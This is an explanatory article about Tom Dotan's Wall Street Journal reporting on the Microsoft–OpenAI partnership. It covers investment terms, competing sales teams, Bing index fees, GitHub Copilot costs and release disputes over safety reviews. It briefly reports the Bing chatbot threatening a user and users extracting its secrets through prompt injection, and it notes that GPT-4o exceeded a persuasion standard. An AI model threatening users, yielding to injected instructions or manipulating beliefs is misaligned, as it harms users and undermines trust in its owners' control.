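# Tom Dotan's Wall Street Journal reporting on Microsoft and OpenAI

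## The reporter, the two companies and their agreement

Tom Dotan is an American technology journalist who covered Microsoft for The Wall Street Journal from January 2023 to April 2025, when he moved to Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital. He started at the Journal a few weeks after OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released its chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer. It paid for much of OpenAI's work, supplied the computers that trained and ran OpenAI's models, and built those models into its own software. Both companies sold the technology to businesses.

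Dotan's articles, several written with colleagues, described how people inside that arrangement saw it. The articles are relevant to AI safety because OpenAI's founders had designed the company so that investors could not decide how it developed powerful AI. Dotan's sources could see how that design worked in practice with a partner that had committed billions of dollars and had its own products to release.

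### Dotan's career and his articles

Dotan earned a master's degree in online journalism at the University of Southern California. He reported on politics as a freelancer, then covered technology for the Los Angeles Business Journal, including online video and the film industry's disputes with tech companies. In 2014 he joined The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. He later covered Google, its parent company Alphabet and YouTube for Insider. Roush (2023) announced his move to the Journal in *WSJ hires Dotan to cover Microsoft and business tech* on 6 January 2023. He therefore went from covering Google, Microsoft's main rival in search, to covering Microsoft in the month it announced its biggest investment in OpenAI.

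His main Journal articles on the partnership are these:

- 13 June 2023: *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom*, by Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman, on rivalry between the companies and their disagreements over release dates.
- September 2023: *The Executive Trying to Make Microsoft Smarter About AI*, by Dotan alone, a profile of Kevin Scott, the Microsoft chief technology officer who led the company into the partnership.
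- 20 November 2023: *Sam Altman to Join Microsoft Following OpenAI Ouster*, by Berber Jin, Seetharaman, Dotan and Keach Hagey, written in the days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive. Altman returned to OpenAI that same week.
- 12 June 2024: *Microsoft's Nadella Is Building an AI Empire*, by Dotan and Jin, on the efforts of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to rely on more than one supplier of AI.
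- 24 January 2025: *Stargate Deal Shows Microsoft Drifting Further From OpenAI*, by Dotan and Seetharaman, on a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced with Oracle and the investor SoftBank.

The Journal gave the last of these a different headline online, *OpenAI's Stargate Deal Heralds Shift Away From Microsoft*. Dotan discussed the subject on two of the paper's podcasts, on 24 and 28 January. The Benton Institute, which collects news on communications policy, also lists under his name an article on a federal antitrust inquiry into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and another on how Microsoft's Bing failed to take search traffic from Google.

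Readers sometimes credit Dotan with Journal articles that he did not write. Jin and Corrie Driebusch reported on the October 2024 negotiations over Microsoft's equity in OpenAI, as TipRanks noted at the time. Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey wrote the April 2025 article on relations between Altman and Nadella, and Jin led the paper's coverage of the partnership later that year, after Dotan had left. Dotan wrote about Microsoft again in *Microsoft's Big AI Hire Can't Match OpenAI* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2025) on 25 April 2025, the day Newcomer introduced him as its new senior correspondent.

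### Money and computers in exchange for models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, feared that Google would gain sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, explained why the nonprofit turned to Microsoft. Musk had pledged $1 billion, but he left after a dispute over control and withdrew the pledge. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations in all its time as a nonprofit, far too little for the data centres that ever larger models required. Altman needed both cash and computing power, which a big cloud company could provide. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

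*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates he was alarmed about Microsoft's rivals in AI, including OpenAI.

The relationship was already more than financial by September 2020, when Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023. The 2023 round was worth about $10 billion, though Fortune (2023), writing during the talks, could not establish whether the whole sum would be cash or would include the value of Microsoft's services. The difference matters because OpenAI could use Microsoft's computing time to keep running but could not spend it elsewhere.

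It is also imprecise to say, as newspapers do, that Microsoft had "invested" $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, because much of that money was still only promised. In November 2023, Kahn put Microsoft's commitments since 2019 at $13 billion or more, and cited a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of the money. By October 2024 the usual figure was about $13.75 billion, which Confino (2024) took from the Journal.

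In return, Microsoft could use and resell OpenAI's models. It put them into Bing and its office software and offered them directly to customers of Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power. Under an exclusivity term, OpenAI had to get all its cloud computing from Azure. Carpenter (2023), in *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech*, asked whether other large technology companies would make similar deals.

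Some of the terms restricted Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that when Mustafa Suleyman arrived in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, the OpenAI deal barred the company from pursuing AGI by itself and limited the computing power it could use to train any one model. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told the magazine. The deal left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI, a much smaller company, for the pursuit of AGI.

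OpenAI depended on Microsoft at least as heavily. According to documents that Fortune obtained, it lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Its sales rose steeply in 2023, but so did its costs, and Altman said that training GPT-4, its leading model that year, had cost more than $100 million. Kahn argued that OpenAI could not easily switch to another provider, because the specialised chips that AI models run on were scarce everywhere and tens of millions of people were already using its products. Nadella could in principle withhold the next instalment of cash or cut off OpenAI's access to Microsoft's computers, and although OpenAI might have sued, the damage would have come long before any judgment. The companies have since loosened their agreement in stages, most recently in April 2026, when Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026)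 reported that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

### What the 49 per cent was a share of

OpenAI's structure separated investment from voting power, which is unusual for an investment of this size. The nonprofit at the top had a board with six seats in 2023, and Kahn reported that only people with no financial interest in the business could hold them. The nonprofit controlled a holding company, which it owned jointly with employees and venture investors. The holding company owned most of the operating company, in which Microsoft held a minority interest. The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on it.

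People called OpenAI a "capped-profit" company because its investors had a right to part of the profits, up to a limit. Investors first recovered the sum they had put in, then could keep collecting until their total reached a set multiple of it. The multiple was 100 for the earliest backers and lower for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million on the earliest terms could collect up to $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps went to the nonprofit.

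Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, imagined an ending in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence and the board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The investors would have no legal recourse, because they accepted those terms.

OpenAI issued no conventional shares. Microsoft held a capped claim on its future profits, so the 49 per cent of OpenAI that Microsoft was often said to own can only be its portion of those profits. Dotan and Seetharaman used the figure in June 2023. In the Chinese version of their article published by BlockTempo, a Taiwanese news site, they explained that stopping at 49 per cent helped Microsoft avoid antitrust scrutiny, and they also wrote of Microsoft's considerable shareholding. TechRadar's *There's trouble in AI paradise as Microsoft and OpenAI butt heads* repeated the number as a "49% stake".

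Two later events support this. In November 2023 the board fired Altman and, according to Fortune (2026), told Nadella only minutes before announcing it. The owner of 49 per cent of an ordinary company would expect a say in choosing the directors and earlier notice of such a decision. In October 2024, when OpenAI planned to become a conventional for-profit company, both sides hired investment banks to work out how much equity Microsoft should receive for its investment. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft's governance rights in the new company were also open to negotiation. If Microsoft had already owned 49 per cent of the shares, the two sides would have had much less to negotiate. Levine (2024) still treated the question in his title, *Who Owns OpenAI?*, as open. Microsoft got an actual equity stake only with the restructuring of October 2025.

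Microsoft still had influence over OpenAI. Altman returned within a week of his firing, after pressure from Nadella, other investors and, most of all, OpenAI's own employees. Kahn thought the structure had been "a time bomb" from the day OpenAI took most of its cash and computing power from one company, since whoever supplied the money would have control whatever the legal documents provided. That may go too far, because the board did dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft's permission, as the structure allowed, though it could not keep him out.

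### How to read reports from unnamed sources

Contracts and company charts set out who had the right to do what, but Dotan relied heavily on "people familiar with the matter" for what people actually did. Newspapers use this phrase for sources whose names they know but do not print. A reader can't tell from it how many people spoke, which company employed them, or whether they attended a meeting or heard about it afterwards.

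The June 2023 article by Dotan and Seetharaman contains reported facts, sources' complaints and the reporters' own interpretations. Unnamed people told them that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT. This is a reported fact, which an email or sworn testimony could confirm or refute. Microsoft researchers also complained that most of their colleagues could not see the inner workings of OpenAI's models. The reporters could establish that people were complaining, but this would not show that OpenAI was being unreasonable, since a company has obvious reasons to guard the code and data that make up its main product. The reporters gave their own interpretation when they attributed much of the drama to ordinary infighting and bruised egos, and when they called the partnership an "open relationship", a phrase that Gizmodo repeated with approval.

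An excerpt from the June 2024 article, published by OODA Loop, cites a single unnamed person as saying that Microsoft "could" switch some future products from OpenAI's technology to a model that Suleyman's team was building. Directly afterwards, in the same paragraph, Dotan and Jin give their own judgment of Nadella, describing his approach as emblematic of his decade in charge and crediting him with helping Microsoft leapfrog its competitors.

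People who talk to reporters usually want something. Microsoft's researchers had a grievance to air, because they had watched spending on their own AI work shrink while billions went to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff stood to gain from a public record that they had urged caution over Bing before its chatbot embarrassed Microsoft. Dotan has been fairly open about such motives. When he and Renbarger wrote about Suleyman lashing out at senior OpenAI staff because his team lacked access to a new model, Dotan remarked that OpenAI didn't seem to mind the story being out there. Readers have reason to ask what the other side would have added, though a source's motive doesn't make an account false.

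Three days after the June 2023 article appeared, Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform, gave an interview to The Korea Economic Daily. *Microsoft defies media report of issues in tie with OpenAI* (Seo, 2023) quoted him calling the relationship "very positive" and conceding disagreements, "but nothing that's been substantial in any way". Boyd was selling OpenAI's models to some 4,500 Azure customers at the time and could hardly have said anything else. His quoted remarks don't contradict any of the specific events that Dotan and Seetharaman described, but they cast doubt on the article's interpretation by disputing how much the quarrels mattered.

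TechRadar, Gizmodo, Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT) and Windows Central, in *Recapping Microsoft's layered relationship with OpenAI*, were among those that retold the Journal's June 2023 article within days. They all drew on that article, so together they count as one source. Fortune's 2026 account of clashes over customers and the sharing of technology is stronger corroboration because another newsroom produced it three years later, although its reporters may well have spoken to some of the same people.

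Dotan's named contacts deserve as much thought as his unnamed ones. He talked often with Nadella and Nadella's deputies, and such conversations give a reporter knowledge that outsiders lack but also regularly expose him to the company's view of itself. In *The Trials of Satya Nadella*, Dotan (2026) recalled the image of Nadella as the man who had won the AI race for Microsoft and admitted, "I helped create it." By then he thought the image was badly out of date. He cited estimates that Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, had 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT.

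## Partners selling to the same customers

The June 2023 article by Dotan and Seetharaman also ran under the headline *Microsoft and OpenAI Forge Awkward Partnership as Tech's New Power Couple*, and much of the awkwardness was about customers. The reporters used "open relationship" to mean that the two companies worked closely together on AI but did not sell it exclusively through each other. OpenAI could supply Microsoft's rivals, and Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models to companies that OpenAI wanted as its own customers. OpenAI still had to get all its cloud computing from Azure, so Microsoft stood to earn something from OpenAI's sales even when it lost the customer.

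### Two sales teams with one product

Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models as part of Azure, and OpenAI sold the same access directly. Some companies told the Journal that OpenAI's salespeople had pitched to them and that the Azure team had later made the same offer. According to BlockTempo, some of them found this confusing.

The two companies' offers weren't always identical. Longport's *OpenAI+Microsoft, a seemingly mismatched technological alliance* (2023) combined the Journal's findings with earlier ones from The Information. OpenAI began selling access to Whisper, its speech-recognition model, on 1 March 2023, before Azure did. The language-learning company Duolingo and the payments company Stripe bought access to GPT-4 from OpenAI before its public release, while Azure's customers had to queue. In internal documents, Microsoft instructed its salespeople to tell customers that Azure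 had all the same features, which can't have been true of Whisper in early March. They were also to say that Azure suited large businesses better and that OpenAI's own service had "limited enterprise features" and "less security/privacy features".

OpenAI was also hiring people to sell to large companies, Azure's natural market. It recruited Aliisa Rosenthal from the software company WalkMe as head of sales in June 2022, and James Dyett from Stripe to look after strategic customers in February 2023. Both hires suggest that OpenAI meant to build a serious sales business of its own.

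Salesforce, an old rival of Microsoft that sells software for managing customers, used OpenAI's technology in Einstein GPT. The product could write marketing emails, as could Microsoft's Viva Sales, which also ran on OpenAI's models. The two companies were therefore offering businesses much the same AI, and Microsoft had paid for a good part of its development.

Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, thought this would get worse. "The conflict is they'll both be trying to make money with similar products," he told the Journal, as quoted by DailyAI. OpenAI needed revenue to cover its costs, and Microsoft needed a return on its spending. Both were looking for it among the same businesses, so they would have competed even if their sales teams had got along.

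The Journal contrasted Etzioni's comment with a remark by Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer. She made it on an investor call in April, in reply to a Morgan Stanley analyst who asked how the partnership appeared in Microsoft's accounts. "When we grow, it helps them, and when they grow, it helps us," she said, according to Microsoft's transcript. She explained that OpenAI was an Azure customer like any other, so Microsoft recorded revenue when OpenAI used Azure to serve its own customers. Nadella said on the same call that consumer technology companies that had never bought anything from Azure, for example, were now "spinning essentially Azure meters" because they had gone to OpenAI.

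This answers part of Etzioni's argument well. When OpenAI beat the Azure team to a contract, Microsoft lost the customer but still sold the computing. It presumably earned something from Einstein GPT in the same way. Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's profits, which Longport put at 75 per cent until Microsoft had recovered its investment and 49 per cent after that, up to the cap. But OpenAI was making heavy losses, so for the time being its payments for Azure mattered far more than the profit share.

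Hood's account still has gaps. She did not explain how Microsoft's growth helped OpenAI. Some of the money OpenAI spent on Azure had come from Microsoft's own investment, so Microsoft was recording some of its own cash as revenue. Longport wrote that OpenAI used Azure's computers for free, which is hard to reconcile with what Hood told investors. Her argument also depended on OpenAI running its models only on Azure. If OpenAI could use another company's computers, Microsoft might earn no cloud revenue from a sale it lost to OpenAI.

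AI sales were still small in the spring of 2023. Hood forecast that Azure's revenue would grow by 26 to 27 per cent in the next quarter, with roughly one percentage point of that coming from AI services. A few lost contracts would hardly have shown in Microsoft's results, which may be why Boyd called the disagreements insubstantial that June. The sales teams were competing over who would have the customers if the market became large.

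### Search engines and the price of Bing's index

In search, Microsoft could do more than compete with OpenAI for customers. It could make OpenAI's models expensive for other companies to use.

A search engine needs an index, a catalogue of web pages that is very expensive to build and keep up to date. Only Google and Microsoft index the entire web, according to DailyAI. The Journal reported that Google did not license its index, so many smaller search engines, including DuckDuckGo, relied heavily on Bing's. These smaller companies were also promising customers for OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Dotan and Seetharaman that OpenAI had discussed licences with various search engines over the previous 12 months.

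When Microsoft released the new Bing, which had a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, it changed its terms for search engines that licensed Bing's index. They would pay much higher fees if they added their own AI chatbots. The rule applied whichever company had made the chatbot's model, so it protected Bing against all AI suppliers, including OpenAI. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* added that in March 2023 Microsoft had told licensees they could not use Bing's results in AI products that competed with its chatbot.

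DuckDuckGo had just launched such a product that March. DuckAssist used models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to write short answers to users' questions, as Techzine's *Instant Answers* noted. DuckDuckGo withdrew it a few weeks later. Thurrott attributed the withdrawal to the new fees. BlockTempo's version of the article describes the fees and then reports that DuckDuckGo shut the feature down, but it doesn't quote DuckDuckGo on why. The fees are the obvious explanation, but DuckAssist was also an experiment, and DuckDuckGo may have had other reasons to end it.

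Hood's argument doesn't fit this case well. Every answer DuckAssist produced with an OpenAI model would have added a little to OpenAI's use of Azure, and so to Microsoft's revenue. But Microsoft set fees that discouraged such products. It evidently valued Bing's head start in AI search more than the extra cloud business, and OpenAI lost potential customers as a result.

Later reporting supports the account of the fees. In May 2025 WIRED reported that Microsoft would shut down the service that sold Bing's search results to software developers. WIRED also found that Microsoft had raised its fees and restricted what buyers could do with the data, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Cuts Off Access To Bing Search Data*. DuckDuckGo was among the larger customers that told WIRED the closure would not affect them, according to NetChoice's *Microsoft Cuts Off Access to Bing Search Data*.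 The 2023 terms kept AI out of DuckDuckGo only temporarily. Its AI answers returned, at first drawing only on Wikipedia, and heise online's *Duck.ai and Assist* reported that they had left the test phase and could use the whole web.

### Competition inside Microsoft

Microsoft's own AI researchers were in a different kind of contest with OpenAI, over access, money and chips.

Their complaint about access did not apply to every team at Microsoft. In a passage that Gizmodo Australia reproduced, Dotan and Seetharaman wrote that a select few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights can run or alter the model. Most other employees had to treat OpenAI's models "like they would any other outside vendor", which in practice means sending the model requests and reading its responses. Researchers with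 only this access can test how a model behaves, but they can't look inside it to find out why or retrain it to see what changes.

So Microsoft as a company had the weights, and the limit on access applied to its staff. Each additional team with access would have been another way for the weights to leak.

Nadella also criticized the researchers' results. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* described a December 2022 outburst, reported by The Information, in which he said OpenAI's 250 people were doing better AI work than Microsoft's 1,500 and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" Microsoft did not comment on that report, and its spokesperson dismissed the Journal's article as "rumors or speculation".

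In the September 2023 profile, Dotan portrayed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as a relative newcomer who had changed the company's approach to AI by putting billions into an unproven start-up instead of relying only on its own teams. Dotan also described how Microsoft rationed AI chips in OpenAI's favour. Microsoft's researchers could not use the chips that trained or ran OpenAI's models, which limited the work they could attempt from day to day.

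Microsoft's financial plans were consistent with the complaint that it was spending less on its own AI work. Hood told investors in April 2023 that capital spending, which was $7.8 billion in the quarter just ended, would rise materially because of investment in AI infrastructure. She also said that growth in operating expenses, which include salaries and research, would stay low. Hood didn't mention in-house AI research, but a budget like that allows more growth in spending on data centres than on researchers.

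### What GitHub Copilot cost to run

Hood's argument depended on growth being good for the growing company. But in October 2023, Dotan and Seetharaman reported that one of Microsoft's most successful AI products had been losing money on each user.

GitHub Copilot is an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, launched it in 2021, and it was the first consumer product to run on OpenAI's models. Individuals paid $10 a month for it. OnMSFT quoted the Journal's report that in the first few months of 2023 the company "was losing on average more than $20 a month per user". The reporters' only source for this was an unnamed person familiar with the figures.

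Individual subscribers paid $10 a month and the average loss per user was more than $20, so the average user cost more than $30 a month to serve, over three times the subscription price. The same source said that some users were "costing" the company as much as $80 a month, which could mean either the loss or the whole cost of serving them. If $80 was the loss, those users cost about $90 each to serve. If it was the whole cost, as TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly losing huge amounts of money on GitHub Copilot* took it to be, the loss was about $70.

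The $30 figure also assumes that everyone paid $10, but businesses paid $19 a user and students could use Copilot free. A $20 loss implies a cost of $39 for a business user but $20 for a student. Unless the mix of users is known, the average cost could be anywhere in that range or somewhat above it. A small number of people who used Copilot all day could also have produced much of the loss, while the typical subscriber cost little.

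GitHub disputed the report. Analytics India Magazine's *GitHub Copilot is All Gain, No Pain for Microsoft* cited Mario Rodriguez, then GitHub's vice-president of product, who replied that Copilot was thriving and bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. That doesn't show that Copilot was profitable, since its costs could have been larger than its revenue. Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive, addressed costs directly that November in an interview with Albergotti (2023), in *GitHub’s AI coding assistant, Copilot, is a moneymaker*. He said that the cost of running Copilot for each user "is lower than the price that we're charging", and attributed the improvement to faster chips, better-optimised models and smarter applications.

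Dohmke and the Journal's source could both have been right, because the source described the first months of 2023 and Dohmke was speaking in November about the present. He did not say when Copilot had begun to make money. But GitHub also denied the Journal's figures, and neither side published accounts that would show who was right. Dohmke's measure covered only the cost of running the service, and for a Microsoft subsidiary that cost depends partly on what Microsoft charges it for computers and models.

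If the source was right, Nadella's remarks to investors in April 2023 look awkward. When an analyst asked how Microsoft would charge for its other AI assistants, Nadella cited GitHub Copilot as the example and said Microsoft would do the same "pretty much across the board". Microsoft later priced the assistant for its office software at $30 a month per user, three times the price of an individual GitHub Copilot subscription.

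GitHub kept its flat price for individuals until 2026, then changed what it included. In April GitHub (2026) announced that from 1 June every plan would include a monthly allowance of credits, which users would spend according to how much text the models processed and generated. Rodriguez, by then chief product officer, explained that a quick question and a programming session in which Copilot ran on its own for hours could cost the user the same, and that GitHub had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost", meaning the cost of running the models, but could not continue to.

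GitHub was describing the cost of a newer way of using Copilot, not its costs in 2023. By 2026 Copilot could work through a whole codebase by itself, which takes far more computing than suggesting the next line. But the underlying problem was the one Dotan and Seetharaman had described, a fixed price for a service whose cost rises with every request. They had also reported that technology companies were considering usage-based charges and credits that limit use, and GitHub's new system has both.

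The basic subscription, now called Copilot Pro, still costs $10 a month. In June it came with $10 of credits. By late August GitHub had raised that to $15, and ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* listed a $39 plan with $70 of credits and a new $100 plan, Copilot Max, with $200 of credits. Simple code suggestions still don't use credits. A Pro subscriber whose other use came to $80 in a month at GitHub's listed rates would now use up the $15 and have to pay the other $65 or stop.

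GitHub has also limited who can join Copilot. It paused new subscriptions in the spring and kept the pause for individuals when the new billing began in June. In September it started to readmit business customers who paid by card or PayPal, after closer vetting, and required them to pay for each new user before that person could use Copilot.

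## Release dates and safety warnings

Microsoft and OpenAI also disagreed about when to release products, and Dotan and Seetharaman described two of these disagreements in June 2023. Some people at Microsoft thought OpenAI was launching ChatGPT too soon. A few months later, OpenAI thought Microsoft was launching its Bing chatbot too soon.

### ChatGPT, then Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had told Microsoft about the plan only a few weeks earlier, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. According to the reporters' unnamed sources, some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and employees feared ChatGPT would upstage the new Bing. Some also thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. The reporters did not describe anyone at Microsoft objecting that ChatGPT was unsafe.

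The Bing dispute was about product quality. Microsoft's chatbot was going to run on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. Early in 2023, OpenAI's team suggested that Microsoft slow down, because the model needed more training and reducing its inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. HKCERT quoted the Journal on "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more". Dotan and Seetharaman did not specify what training OpenAI had in mind, but the mention of bizarre answers suggests that at least part of it concerned the model's behavior, not just facts.

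Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Eight days later, Willison (2023) listed its failures in *Bing*. Microsoft's demonstration had been full of errors, and the chatbot had told a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." Users had also got it to reveal company secrets through prompt injection, in which someone types text that a chatbot follows as if its owner had written it. The worst behaviour came in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each one to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that month.

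When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, confirmed that the new Bing had used an early version of it for the previous five weeks, GeekWire reported. The report of OpenAI's warning still depends on unnamed sources. The warning proved accurate, but OpenAI also had a business reason to want Bing delayed, since a later launch would have left ChatGPT with one less competitor for a while. The article does not suggest that this was the motive.

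Microsoft gained little ground on ChatGPT by going ahead. According to BlockTempo, the analytics firm YipitData estimated that ChatGPT had 200 million monthly users by June, and that it had almost twice as many daily search sessions as Bing on computers.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Dotan and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft about Bing and that the two companies quarreled over timing. Their article doesn't show that Microsoft broke any safety rule when it launched Bing. OpenAI's warning was advice that Microsoft could decline, though people who retell the story often treat it as the verdict of a safety review. A quarrel over timing may have nothing to do with safety, as with ChatGPT. A company does break its own rules if it skips a formal review that it and its partner agreed to complete before a release.

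The companies did have a formal release process, which Microsoft (2023) described in a response to the British government for that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to their joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or before a later use in a product. Part of the board's job was to find out what the model could do. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, well before any government required them, and wrote that the companies had used them on several models, including GPT-4. In December 2023 Charles Duhigg described the companies' release protocol favourably in The New Yorker.

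Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024, was less impressed. He told Roose (2024), a New York Times columnist, that such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave a test of Bing in India as an example.

### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which the public would not hear of for months. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

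Parts of this were already public. In February 2023 Windows Central described a test of the chatbot in India the previous November, under the code name "Sidney", and found that users had complained at the time about problems like those that later made headlines. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the test at first, but credited the company with a long record of leadership on AI safety and ethics. Kokotajlo added which model was tested and that the approval was missing.

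Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he withdrew the denial and said that Bing had run "a small flight" in which some of the results came from an early form of GPT-4. A flight is a trial on a portion of a product's users. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but that they received approval later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article has only the denial, so people who read it there will be misinformed.

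Shaw's second statement settles the main facts, because making it was against Microsoft's interest. An early GPT-4 reached members of the public without the review the companies had promised each other. Shaw did not address whether the board acted when it found out. Kokotajlo knew about the missing approval only second-hand, but he was correct.

Shaw also said that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. He did not withdraw this claim. If he is right, the formal process approved the launch that OpenAI's team had advised Microsoft to slow down. The reviewers may have been looking for major risks and not counted a search engine's insults or factual errors among them, or the review may have been weak. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" is also odd, because Microsoft had told the British government that the board's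 processes went back to 2021.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in The New Yorker, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, Microsoft disregarded OpenAI's warnings about the same chatbot twice in a few months.

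*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes another passage, in which OpenAI's own conduct looks worse. As Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. She didn't. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". A separate Windows Central article about Altman's dismissal in 2023 reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in that account. The directors were supposed to make sure that OpenAI put its mission ahead of its investors, which they could hardly do without being told that the largest investor had skipped a safety review.

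### What witnesses said in court

The safety board came up again in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

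According to a court report republished by SarkariForms, McCauley said in her deposition that Altman was dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo, wrongly claiming that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model needed no review by the safety board "before its launch in India". But GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, a year after the Indian test, and OpenAI did not launch it specifically in India. The report probably conflates Microsoft's unapproved test of an early GPT-4 in 2022 with a dispute within OpenAI in 2023 over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the board.

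Another report of the trial, in the Piedmont Exedra, supports this reading. It says Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The report doesn't mention India in describing this claim. Molo put the claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, who replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts he had been asked to assume, so his answer is not evidence that they happened. Murati's deposition does provide such evidence, because she was describing what Altman had said to her.

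Microsoft skipped the review in India, while the accusation in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute is against OpenAI's chief executive and does not concern Microsoft rushing a release.

### Did commercial pressure cause the haste?

The Bing story is a case of competition making AI less safe only if several things are true. The companies must have needed revenue and feared that someone would overtake them. That fear must have made them release a product sooner, and the earlier date must have left less time for testing.

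There is good evidence that both companies needed money, and they were already competing for the same customers. OpenAI's need was more urgent because it was losing heavily, while Microsoft did not depend on Bing to survive.

Microsoft was the only company where Dotan and Seetharaman reported a fear of being overtaken, with employees there worried about ChatGPT. They did not report why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did. OpenAI's founders had worried about Google since 2015, but their concern was who would control AGI, which doesn't explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

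It is much less certain that fear changed the date of Bing's launch. Microsoft launched sooner than OpenAI advised, but the reporters gave no earlier schedule that would show whether it also launched sooner than it had planned. Paul Thurrott, who writes about Microsoft, reasonably suspected that the company had rushed the chatbot out to get more people using its ad-supported search engine, and he said many others thought so too.

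Microsoft had another explanation, which was that a company has to test a product with people. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, in an interview quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He had a point, since long conversations with real users exposed Bing's worst behaviour. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with people in India, and some of them had complained. Mehdi's argument would be stronger if Microsoft had fixed those problems before the launch. A company in a hurry would also favour public testing, so it's hard to tell whether Microsoft wanted to improve the chatbot or release it quickly.

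The Indian test also makes it less clear that haste reduced testing, since it shows that Microsoft did at least some. OpenAI's warning was about training. If the people who decided on the February launch knew of the complaints, they had the test results they needed and went ahead anyway. In that case, more time would have helped only if they had used it to retrain the model.

The June 2023 article makes a fairly good case that Microsoft was hasty, a weaker case that competition was the reason, and almost no case that commercial pressure made OpenAI careless. On Bing, Microsoft was hasty while OpenAI was cautious. OpenAI gave Microsoft little notice before releasing ChatGPT, but that doesn't show how well OpenAI had tested it.

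### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Better evidence about OpenAI comes from its later models. In September 2024, Seetharaman reported in the Journal, without Dotan, on OpenAI's May launch of GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice. OpenAI's leaders wanted to present it before Google's annual developer conference, which left safety staff very little time to test it. After the launch, an analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs or doing something dangerous.

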